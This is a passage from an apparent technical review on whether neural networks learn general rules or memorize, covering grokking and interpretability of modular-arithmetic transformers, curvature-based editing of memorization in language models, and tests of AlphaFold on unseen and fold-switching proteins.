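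In one run on division, the transformer fitted the training half of the table in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization *grokking*. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, however, the transformers never generalized in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

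*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a full table modulo p has p² entries, while the rule is a single operation. Copying the answer from a similar training example doesn't work, because the answer to 5 + 4 is wrong for 5 + 3. So high accuracy on withheld pairs rules out plain lookup, but it doesn't show what the network does instead.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked this out for a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. According to their account, the network first turns each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighboring numbers lie. The network then combines the two inputs in the way that these trigonometric identities describe:

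cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens here only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

The same steps work modulo 7, where 5 + 4 = 9 wraps around to 2. With k = 1, w is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43), with the cosine given first. The identities then give

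cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(w(a+b)) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

which is the point for the number 2. The scores for each answer are in the table below, along with those from a second circle with k = 2.

| Possible answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
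| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One circle is enough to pick out 2, but 2 leads the nearest wrong answers by only 0.38. Adding the second circle increases the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score highest on one circle score lower on the other. Modulo 113, any single circle gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, so a network needs several circles for a safe margin. Nanda and colleagues' network used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

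They tested this account by removing or replacing parts of the network's computation, which gives much stronger evidence than the waves alone. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its *loss* (the error that training tries to reduce), while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the main processing layer with short trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. When they removed the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

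### Tracking memorization and the rule separately

Because they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure the two parts of the network separately. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rule improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It is low when the network has memorized the pairs, because memorization doesn't depend on those frequencies, and it rises once the network depends on the rule.

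| Passes through the training data | Loss on training pairs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network first memorized the pairs. From about pass 1,400 it gradually learned the rule and began to use it even for pairs it had already memorized, although the ordinary losses on training and unseen pairs changed little. Training included a penalty on large weights, and the rule needed smaller weights than memorization did. In the last phase this penalty removed the remaining memorization, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only then. Someone who tested the network's answers at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorized the pairs, even though most of the rule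 was already in place.

Both measures depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network, so nobody could have used the measures to predict the jump. They are also specific to this task.

### What later work added

The long delay depends on how the experimenter sets up the training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) notes that networks generalize without the delay when they train on a larger share of the table. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the delay on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay to memorized solutions needing larger weights than general ones. All 20 of its networks that learned modular multiplication showed the delay. On a task where memorizing did not need larger weights, the networks generalized without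 the delay, as the theory predicts. So a sudden late jump is not a general sign that a network has found a rule, and the lack of a jump doesn't suggest lookup.

A network can contain most of a rule even when its answers show no sign of it. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained simple networks to add modulo 97 after giving 30% of the training pairs wrong answers. The networks got 0.40% of unseen pairs right, which is worse than chance. Swaroop then measured the frequency and position of the main wave in each neuron's weights and replaced the weights with matching perfect waves. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% right.

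Swaroop's rebuilding procedure gave only chance accuracy when applied to random weights, so most of the information needed to recover the rule must have come from the networks rather than from Swaroop. Swaroop did supply the clean shape of the waves, which raised accuracy early in training. When Swaroop rebuilt networks that had only just finished memorizing, accuracy was 67% to 86% with idealized wave heights but 37% to 63% with the heights the networks had learned.

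The procedure can also miss an arithmetic rule that a network has learned. Networks with a different type of neuron (tanh) got 99.6% of unseen pairs right, but their rebuilt versions got under 1% right, because the waves in these networks line up in a slightly different way.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained a network on data in which 80% of the answers were wrong. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, accuracy on unseen pairs was nearly perfect. The removed frequencies reproduced most of the wrong answers but contributed little to correct ones. Dividing the network by neuron instead of by frequency worked less well, which suggests that single neurons contribute to both the general rule and the memorized errors. Separating the two required knowing beforehand that the rule consisted of waves.

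Researchers have also disagreed about the rule itself. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock and argued that some networks use another, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and its score for answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a number that depends on how far apart the inputs are. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, and a one-circle Clock gives the right answer a score of 1.00 both times. A Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average lies near the center.

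Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with the outputs of a network whose attention (the part of a transformer that weighs its inputs against each other) was held constant. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network got only 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely at certain distances between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because each circle worked at distances where the others were weak.

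Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reexamined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues released. They studied all the neurons of one frequency together and found nearly the same arrangement in the supposed Clock as in the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

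In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all these networks use one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, the theorem implies that it must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. The number of frequencies a network needs to separate the right answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

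In all of these accounts, the network represents numbers as points on circles and ends with scores that peak at a + b. The accounts differ on the step in between, even though Nanda and colleagues had described their network as fully reverse-engineered. None of them involves a table of answers, so the finding that these networks use a rule is better supported than any particular version of the rule.

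### Separating memorization from other computation in the weights

Language models are far too large to describe in this way. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a property that would separate memorization from other computation across many examples at once. They used *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. They reasoned that many inputs depend on the weights behind a shared skill, while a memorized passage depends on weights that hardly matter for anything else.

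Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples. One direction in its weights has a curvature of 1 for every example, so its average curvature is 1. Another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized passage and 0 for the rest, so its average is only 0.1. The second direction looks flat on average, even though the memorized passage is very sensitive to it. Removing the flattest directions should therefore damage recitation more than shared skills.

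Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation (K-FAC). For each layer it needs only two sets of statistics, one on the activations that enter the layer and one on how the loss responds to the layer's output. These split the layer's weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with the curvature of each piece approximately λᵢμⱼ

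Here vⱼ is a pattern in the incoming activations and μⱼ is its average strength. uᵢ is a pattern in the layer's output and λᵢ is how strongly the loss responds to it. Cᵢⱼ is how much of each piece the matrix contains. The researchers ranked the pieces by curvature, kept the highest until they accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data.

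The edit reduced the share of memorized passages that the model could reproduce word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On historical quotations that were not used to tune the method, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. With a competing method, which was trained directly on memorized passages, the model could still reproduce 60% of the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of error in predicting the next word) from 19.0 to 22.8.

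The edit affected other abilities unequally, as these ranges across several tests show:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit harmed tasks in roughly the order one would expect if it removed stored information. Performance fell more on recalling a fact than on finding it in a supplied text, and more on rare facts than on common ones. The model lost 78% of its original accuracy on questions about who runs a company, while its accuracy on questions about a country's largest city barely changed.

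Mathematics is harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say the model may have memorized such sums, or exact calculation may depend on weights that few other tasks use. Curvature can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures how widely the model uses a piece of its weights, not what that piece does. A correct pendulum formula inside a language model might also have low curvature, since very little text involves the periods of pendulums.

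Merullo and colleagues also tried an edit that ignored curvature and ranked pieces by their size in the matrix, and its results are another reason to be careful about the role of curvature. In the same 7B model, this edit cut recitation to 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, and it harmed performance on ordinary text about as much as the curvature edit did. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a smaller model, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the size-based one. The researchers also used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit, and they warn that removed memories may return with further training.

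A test on image classifiers gives cleaner evidence, because the researchers created the memorized examples themselves by giving 10% of the training images random labels. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorized label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. So the classifier could already recognize most of the mislabeled images, but the memorized labels had overridden its answers.

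All these results concern many examples together, but a scientist usually wants to know about a single answer. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied a related measure, the curvature of the loss as the input changes. Curvature on new images separated from curvature on training images as the model shifted into memorization. But for individual images, the measure did not reflect how many copies the training data contained. To judge individual images, the study went back to comparing models trained with and without each one.

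### Limits of the evidence, and some replies

A probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use. This objection to reading forces from the orbit transformer applies even to the simple addition networks. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the table that turns numbers into waves contained six strong frequencies, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Zhong and colleagues found six circles in one of their networks. Three of them alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave only 16.7%. A probe would have found all six. Researchers usually address the objection by changing or removing the quantity and checking whether the network's answer changes, as both teams did.

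Causal tests can also mislead. If a network runs several copies of a mechanism, removing one may have little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the mechanism is unimportant. Large changes to the activations can also make a network fail for reasons unrelated to the part under study, just as unnatural inputs can. Making small changes or patching in activations from real inputs reduces this risk.

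An explanation may also cover only part of what a network does. Nanda and colleagues' formula accounted for 95% of the variation in their network's outputs, and removing the rest improved the answers. But in networks that Swaroop trained on data that included wrong answers, a similar formula correctly described a rule in the weights and still could not predict the networks' answers. It is therefore important to check how much of a network's behavior, including its errors, an explanation reproduces.

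Explanations that seem well supported can still be wrong. McCracken and colleagues describe how one team concluded that networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a list) did so with matrix multiplication, and proposed that the same method worked for a whole class of such tasks. A second team trained networks under identical conditions and found that the networks sorted the permutations into groups instead.

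A mechanism found on some inputs may not run on others. One of Power and colleagues' tasks was to divide x by y if y is odd and to subtract y from x if it is even. A researcher who examined only odd values of y could correctly describe how a network divides and still be wrong about the other half of the table. Researchers can check for this by using the proposed mechanism to predict results on new inputs, preferably ones where it should fail. The Pizza formula passed this kind of test when accuracy collapsed at the distances where the formula predicted it would.

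Even a general mechanism can contain small lookup tables. Nanda and colleagues' network begins by replacing each number with cosines and sines stored in a table, which has one row for each of the 113 numbers. With only those rows, it can handle 12,769 sums, and it correctly adds pairs that were not in its training data. People similarly add long numbers by a general procedure that relies on memorized sums of single digits. But a symbol that never appeared in training would have no usable row in the network's table, so it helps to know which steps of a mechanism depend on stored entries and which new cases would need a missing entry.

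Freeborn expects most deep learning systems to have many fragments of ability that each work reliably within a limited area. If so, finding one elegant mechanism is weak evidence about how the rest of the model works. Nanda and colleagues also note that their analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network had only one layer and one task.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) distinguishes understanding how a model computes its output from connecting that computation to what scientists know about the system. Making that connection was easy for modular addition, because anyone who recognizes the cosines and sines can look up the identities. But when a scientific model predicts something that scientists do not yet understand, there may be no known formula to compare its mechanism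 with. Researchers then have to use the mechanism to predict new measurements and test those predictions.

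## Do protein folding models work on folds they have not seen?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists call the chain's overall three-dimensional arrangement its *fold*. Most folds combine helices, where the chain coils like a spring, with strands, where it runs nearly straight beside other strands to form a sheet. Two proteins share a fold if they have roughly the same helices and strands, packed in the same way and connected in the same order. Long chains often contain several *domains*, compact units each with its own fold.

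Proteins with very different sequences can share a fold, so a protein with an unfamiliar sequence often has a known fold. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* (Jänes and Beltrao, 2024) cites an analysis of the first 365,000 structures in the public database of predictions by DeepMind's AlphaFold2. About 92% of the domains matched known superfamilies, which are groups of proteins with a common ancestor. A model could therefore predict most natural proteins correctly and still fail on every new fold.

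### From sequence to structure

AlphaFold2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), which has one row for each related protein and one column for each position. The MSA is useful because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, which is called *coevolution*. In the invented example below, the amino acids at positions 12 and 47 touch, and their opposite charges attract.

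| Related protein | Position 12 | Position 47 | Position 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | negative | small |
| B | positive | negative | large |
| C | negative | positive | small |
| D | negative | positive | large |

A mutation that flips the charge at position 12 alone would make positions 12 and 47 repel each other, so it tends to survive only where position 47 has flipped too. Position 80 varies independently. Four rows could show this pattern by chance, but thousands of rows showing it would be good evidence that positions 12 and 47 are neighbors in the folded protein. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98% of coevolving pairs are close in space.

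A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs. Knowing which pairs are close together narrows down the chain's shape, much as a list of distances between towns is enough to sketch a map. This does not require having seen the same shape before, so coevolution could serve as a general mechanism even for a new fold. The protein does need enough relatives that share its fold.

The first stage of AlphaFold2's network, the Evoformer, repeatedly updates its representation of the MSA and a table of relations between every pair of positions. The second stage places three backbone atoms of each amino acid in space. The network can run again with its own output as an extra input, which is called recycling. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, the pLDDT. Users can supply the known structure of a related protein as a *template*, but Jänes and Beltrao note that leaving templates out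 barely reduces accuracy.

To compare a predicted structure with a measured one, researchers often use the *TM-score*:

TM-score = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

Here L is the length of the protein, and dᵢ is the distance between amino acid i's positions in the two structures after they have been laid over each other as closely as possible. The distance d₀ grows with L and is about 3.7 Å for a chain of 100 amino acids (one angstrom, Å, is a ten-billionth of a meter). A perfectly placed amino acid adds 1 to the sum, one off by d₀ adds one half, and one far off adds almost nothing. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives 0.5 as the level above which two structures have the same fold.

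### Blind tests

The main test of structure prediction is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories give the organizers proteins whose structures are not yet public, research groups predict the structures from the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. The measured structures therefore cannot be in anyone's training data, but structures of related proteins can.

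Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, assessed the single-chain predictions made in 2024. In the main phase, they divided 42 targets into 74 units, most of them single domains. For every unit, the best model submitted by any group had the right fold. Most groups got one fold wrong, that of T1207-D1, a fragment of a bird virus protein. The experimenters had cut the protein short, and a stretch that is probably a helix in the full protein folded back to join a sheet in the fragment. Most models still showed the helix. One group that generated very large numbers of candidates got the fold right in four of its five models.

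Yuan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between accuracy and whether a sensitive sequence search could find a template among the published structures. If the models had been copying the nearest known relative, accuracy should have been lower for targets without a template. This works like a similarity-stratified test based on sequence. But a sequence search can miss proteins that share a fold but little sequence, so some targets without a template may still have had familiar folds. CASP once assessed new folds separately, but it has judged all single proteins together since 2022.

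*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no gain in single-chain accuracy between CASP15 (2022) and CASP16 (2024), probably because the predictions already agree with the measurements about as well as experimental error allows. Accuracy depended only slightly on the depth of the multiple sequence alignment (MSA), but very few targets had shallow alignments. CASP16 is therefore good evidence about proteins with many known relatives, but much weaker evidence about new folds that have none.

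The first reports from CASP17, which ended in Rome in late 2026, are about rankings. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains. The team's system gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs and selects among their candidates. CASP listed 269 registered groups, and the rankings compare them with one another, so they don't show whether every fold was right. The assessors' paper with that information for CASP16 appeared the year after the competition.

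General-purpose language models have also started to predict protein structures. According to the summary published with *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), coding agents do reasonably well when they can search sequence and structure databases and much worse when they cannot, which suggests that they rely on retrieval at run time. Ouyang tested Anthropic's Mythos model with controls for memorization and states the conclusion in the paper's title: *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*.

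### Retraining without whole groups of structures

Retraining a model with some proteins held out gives more direct evidence about unseen folds. DeepMind did not release everything needed to retrain AlphaFold2, but a separate team built OpenFold, which has the same architecture and public training data. Jänes and Beltrao recount that the team left whole protein families out of the training data and, in the most extreme runs, trained OpenFold only on proteins built from one kind of local structure, such as helices. The retrained networks still generalized to families they had not seen.

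OpenFold could predict sheets after training only on helices, so it must have used something other than stored examples of sheets. The obvious candidate is the multiple sequence alignment, which was also available for the test proteins. The results therefore support coevolution as a general mechanism, but they don't show that the network could fold a new protein from its sequence alone.

AlphaFold2 may have a second general mechanism. A protein tends to settle into the arrangement with the lowest free energy, and older prediction programs ranked candidate structures with hand-written estimates of that energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed in 2022 that AlphaFold2 has learned an approximate energy function. On this hypothesis, coevolution brings the network close to the right shape, and the learned function helps it find the best structure nearby. To test this, they removed the MSA and supplied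 candidate structures as templates, and AlphaFold2 could still rank the candidates by how well they fitted the sequence.

Such a ranking would apply to new folds as well as old ones if it reflected the physics of how amino acids pack together. It could also reflect familiarity, because good candidates for a natural protein tend to look like the natural proteins in the training data. Proteins with two real structures help separate these explanations.

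### Proteins with two folds

*Fold-switching proteins* rearrange their helices and strands in response to conditions in the cell. For example, one end of the bacterial protein RfaH changes from a pair of helices into a sheet when RfaH binds to its partners. Lee and Porter cite estimates that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds. These proteins are a useful test because one sequence has two correct structures, and a model that had learned the energies involved should predict both.

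In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 fold-switching proteins. Both structures of each protein were probably in AlphaFold2's training data, and most were probably in AlphaFold3's. The researchers generated more than 280,000 predicted structures and counted a method as successful on a protein when it produced both folds. Two of the methods alter the MSA to bring out the less common fold. SPEACH_AF masks some columns, and AF-cluster groups the rows by sequence similarity.

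| Method | Proteins with both folds found, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, standard versions | 11 |
| AlphaFold2, version for protein complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold3, with binding partners | 7 |
| AlphaFold2 with SPEACH_AF | 7 |
| AlphaFold2 with AF-cluster | 18 |
| Any of these | 32 (35%) |

Seven other fold switchers had a second structure outside the training data. About 280,000 further models of these proteins captured the switch for only one of the seven. These counts alone are weak evidence for memorization, because if the true success rate outside training were also 35%, one success or none in seven would still happen about 23% of the time.

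For several proteins, AlphaFold2 produced the alternative fold from a single sequence, with no MSA and only one pass through the network, so it cannot have relied on coevolution. For RfaH, the MSA contains strong signals for the sheet, yet AlphaFold2 confidently predicts the helices, a structure probably in its training data. An earlier analysis had found coevolution signals for both folds in 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold2 missed one of the folds in 35 of them.

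The results are also evidence against a precise energy function. When Chakravarty and colleagues compared the lower-energy and higher-energy folds of the same proteins, AlphaFold2 favored the lower-energy one half the time, which is no better than chance. This is compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's results, because a rough energy function could separate good candidate structures from poor ones, which may differ a lot in energy, but fail to separate two real folds of one protein, which can differ very little.

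Confidence scores did not help much either. About 30% of all the structures AF-cluster generated matched neither real fold, but among the structures with the highest confidence scores, the share was nearly 70%. Keeping only high-confidence predictions would have discarded many of the correct ones.

#### Removing the second structure from training

Bryant and Noé trained CFold, which uses AlphaFold2's architecture, on a set of structures that left out alternative conformations. Lee and Porter report that it predicted 57% of the omitted conformations correctly. The successes were mostly small or moderate changes, such as two domains swinging apart. Most neighboring amino acids stay neighbors in such a movement, so the same coevolution signals fit both shapes, whereas a fold switch replaces many of the contacts between amino acids.

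In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) ran CFold on eight fold-switching proteins. CFold's training data contained the main structure of all eight but the alternative structure of only one. Given the full MSAs, CFold predicted all nine structures in its training data and none of the seven outside it. The researchers then changed the MSAs in several ways and generated 1,300 to 4,300 structures per protein. With these changes, CFold found one of the seven with high confidence and a TM-score of at least 0.6. At 0.8, the threshold CFold's developers had used, it found none.

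RfaH gives the cleanest comparison. From the same MSA, AlphaFold2 predicted the helices and CFold predicted the sheet, and probably only AlphaFold2 had trained on the helices. But CFold had less training data overall, so AlphaFold2 might have learned broader principles from its larger set. Schafer and Porter think this is less likely, because earlier work found that the architecture performs nearly as well with 10,000 structures as with more than 100,000, and CFold had over 50,000. The most direct test would be to retrain AlphaFold2 with only these alternative structures removed from its training data, which they say would take very large computing resources.

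#### Can the alignment still steer the prediction?

AF-cluster's developers disagree with this reading. They found that AlphaFold2 predicted the two folds of RfaH and of Mad2, a protein involved in cell division, less often after they shuffled the columns of small MSAs, which should destroy coevolution signals. Lee and Porter reply that AlphaFold2 can predict an alternative structure from a small MSA only if it has already trained on that structure, and they argue that coevolution does not drive these predictions. When they gave 12 of the small MSAs to CFold, which had not trained on the alternative structures, none of its 1,200 predictions matched either protein's measured structures.

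Gut, Kleinschmidt and Lemmin (2026), in *Synthetic sequence alignments as programmable probes of learned conformational landscapes*, show how strongly the MSA can influence the predicted structure. For each structure in a set of 87 pairs of folds, they used a design program to generate 128 artificial sequences that should fold into it, and supplied these as the MSA. This recovered 150 of the 174 structures, including some that natural MSAs had failed to produce. Removing the artificial sequences that were more than 30% identical to a close relative reduced accuracy only modestly, so copying from near-identical sequences does not fully explain the result.

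This shows that the models can follow an MSA toward either fold when the signals are clear, but not that they can predict an unknown structure, because the artificial MSAs were written from the target structures. Most of those structures were probably also in the training data, so the MSA may have supplied the geometry or only prompted the network to recall it. Running the same MSAs through CFold would help distinguish these two explanations.

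### When a relative has a different fold

*Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) collects cases in which AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 gave a protein the fold of a close relative. The human protein BCCIP comes in two forms, α and β, whose sequences are about 80% identical but whose structures differ by more than 12 Å. Both models predict β correctly but give α the same shape. The true structure of α was published in 2023, too late to be in either model's training set, and the most similar known structure differed from it by 10 Å.

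The models make a similar mistake with pro-interleukin-18, an immune protein with an extra segment of 36 amino acids that the cell later trims off. The segment changes the protein's structure, but the models confidently predict the shape of the trimmed form. For DZZB, a reconstructed ancestor of proteins that help cells read their genes, they predict the fold of a close relative instead of the new arrangement that experimenters found.

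These proteins are natural counterfactual inputs, since the familiar answer is wrong for them. The errors look like lookup, but a network with no memory of BCCIPβ could make the same mistake if it relied entirely on coevolution. BCCIPβ occurs widely among animals, plants and fungi, while BCCIPα is known only in primates and a few other species, so an MSA for BCCIPα will consist mostly of relatives that fold like BCCIPβ.

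Even if coevolution works as a general mechanism, it recovers the fold shared by a protein family. This is usually also the fold of the protein in question. The virus fragment in CASP16 and the two forms of BCCIP are exceptions, and a deeper MSA would probably not correct the predictions for them.

### Designed proteins that have no relatives

Proteins designed from scratch have no evolutionary relatives, so a model must predict them from the sequence and its weights alone. In *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins*, Orr, Crilly and colleagues (2025) used such proteins to test how well AlphaFold2 predicts the finer geometry of a fold. They chose the Rossmann fold, which is common in enzymes and consists of a sheet with helices on both sides. They used LUCS, a physics-based program, to generate 10,000 versions in which two of the helices varied in position, angle and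 length. A second program chose a sequence for each version.

To find out which designs folded, the researchers displayed the proteins on yeast cells and added enzymes that cut loosely folded chains. They counted a design as stable if it withstood more of each enzyme than 95% of control proteins with scrambled sequences did. By that standard, 5,996 designs were stable.

AlphaFold2 mostly predicted the right fold but shifted the helices toward a more regular version that other researchers had designed years earlier. Among the stable designs, it placed 32.6% of the helices at least 1 Å closer to that older protein than to the intended structure. This resembles giving a memorized typical answer instead of working out each case. AlphaFold3 showed the same tendency.

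Nobody has measured the structures of thousands of these designs, so the intended structures could be wrong in places. Orr and colleagues had measurements for only three earlier designs of this type. In all three, AlphaFold2's prediction was closer to the idealized structure than to the measured one, and in two it noticeably misplaced the helices. A separate model that scores how well a sequence suits a structure also gave better scores to the intended structures than to AlphaFold2's predictions.

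This bias matters in practice because designers often use AlphaFold2 to decide which proteins to make. The usual cutoffs would have kept only 2,835 of the 5,996 stable designs and discarded many of the more unusual shapes.

Orr and colleagues then fine-tuned AlphaFold2 on the stable designs. On withheld Rossmann designs, the share predicted within 1.5 Å of the intended structure rose from 56.6% to 97%, though they say this test was probably easy. They also tested the fine-tuned model on designs based on five other folds, with 10,000 designs for each way of varying them. Accuracy improved in every case, and it did about as well as before on 1,677 natural domains.

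The gains on other folds suggest that the model learned something about geometry in general. But LUCS produced the designs for both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to LUCS. Training on stable designs alone worked better than training on stable and unstable ones together, which is some evidence against this, since LUCS produced both. The five folds were also absent only from the fine-tuning data, and AlphaFold2's original training data may well have included them.

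### When a model generates a protein, is the fold new?

Other models generate protein structures instead of predicting them. Their developers often claim that many outputs have new folds, because a search finds no similar protein. *Is Retrieval All You Need?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference with a retrieval baseline called RetFold. It uses short helices to join three known domains from CATH, a database that classifies domains by fold. RetFold needs no training and takes about two seconds per structure on an ordinary processor.

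Every RetFold structure therefore contains complete known domains. But when Xu and colleagues compared the whole chains of 500 structures with 34,653 domains in CATH, the usual test found a match for only 20.0% of the structures and would have counted the rest as new.

The main reason is a *length ceiling*. The usual test divides the TM-score's sum by the length of the generated chain, and each matched amino acid adds at most 1. A known domain of length L_known therefore cannot score more than L_known / L_chain, however exact the match. The median domain in the database has 132 amino acids. Against a chain of 500, it can score at most 132/500, or 0.26, well below the 0.5 needed for a match. The effect is clear in the outputs of RFdiffusion, a widely used generator:

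| Length of generated chain | Known domains long enough to score 0.5 | Matches found, dividing by chain length | Matches found, dividing by known domain's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 56% | 61% |
| 200 | 70% | 1% | 52% |
| 300 | 41% | about 0% | 33% |
| 400 | 24% | about 0% | 25% |
| 500 | 13% | about 0% | 32% |

Nearly all RFdiffusion structures of 200 amino acids or more look new when their similarity score against known domains is divided by the length of the generated chain. A quarter to a half of the same structures match a known domain when the score is divided by that domain's length instead.

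#### Choosing a score

Researchers can also divide by the length of the region that aligns, which ignores everything outside it. Suppose a generated chain has 300 amino acids and a known domain has 120. For each of the three choices, the table gives the highest possible score if the chain contains an exact copy of the domain, and if only 40 amino acids happen to match. The last two columns give the false-positive rates that Xu and colleagues measured.

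| Sum divided by length of | Exact copy | Chance match of 40 | False positives at 0.5 | False positives at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned region | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90.0% | 50.6% |
| Generated chain | 0.40 | 0.13 | 21.1% | 3.8% |
| Known domain | 1.00 | 0.33 | 30.0% | 5.4% |

To measure false positives, Xu and colleagues took each domain in the database, removed all other domains with the same fold, and searched the rest. Any remaining match counted as false. By the aligned-region score, 90% of the domains still had a match, so a match by that score is almost no evidence of a shared fold. The chain-length score gave few false positives in this test, but the test used single domains, and the length ceiling matters much less for them than for long chains.

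Only the known-domain score performed well on both tests, and only with a threshold of 0.7, at which it matched all 500 RetFold structures. For six generators designed to produce whole proteins freely, the rate was between 0% and 4.4%. Two systems built mainly to design proteins that bind a target had much higher rates, 47.2% and 88.4%, but Xu and colleagues ran them without a target and warn against drawing general conclusions about such systems.

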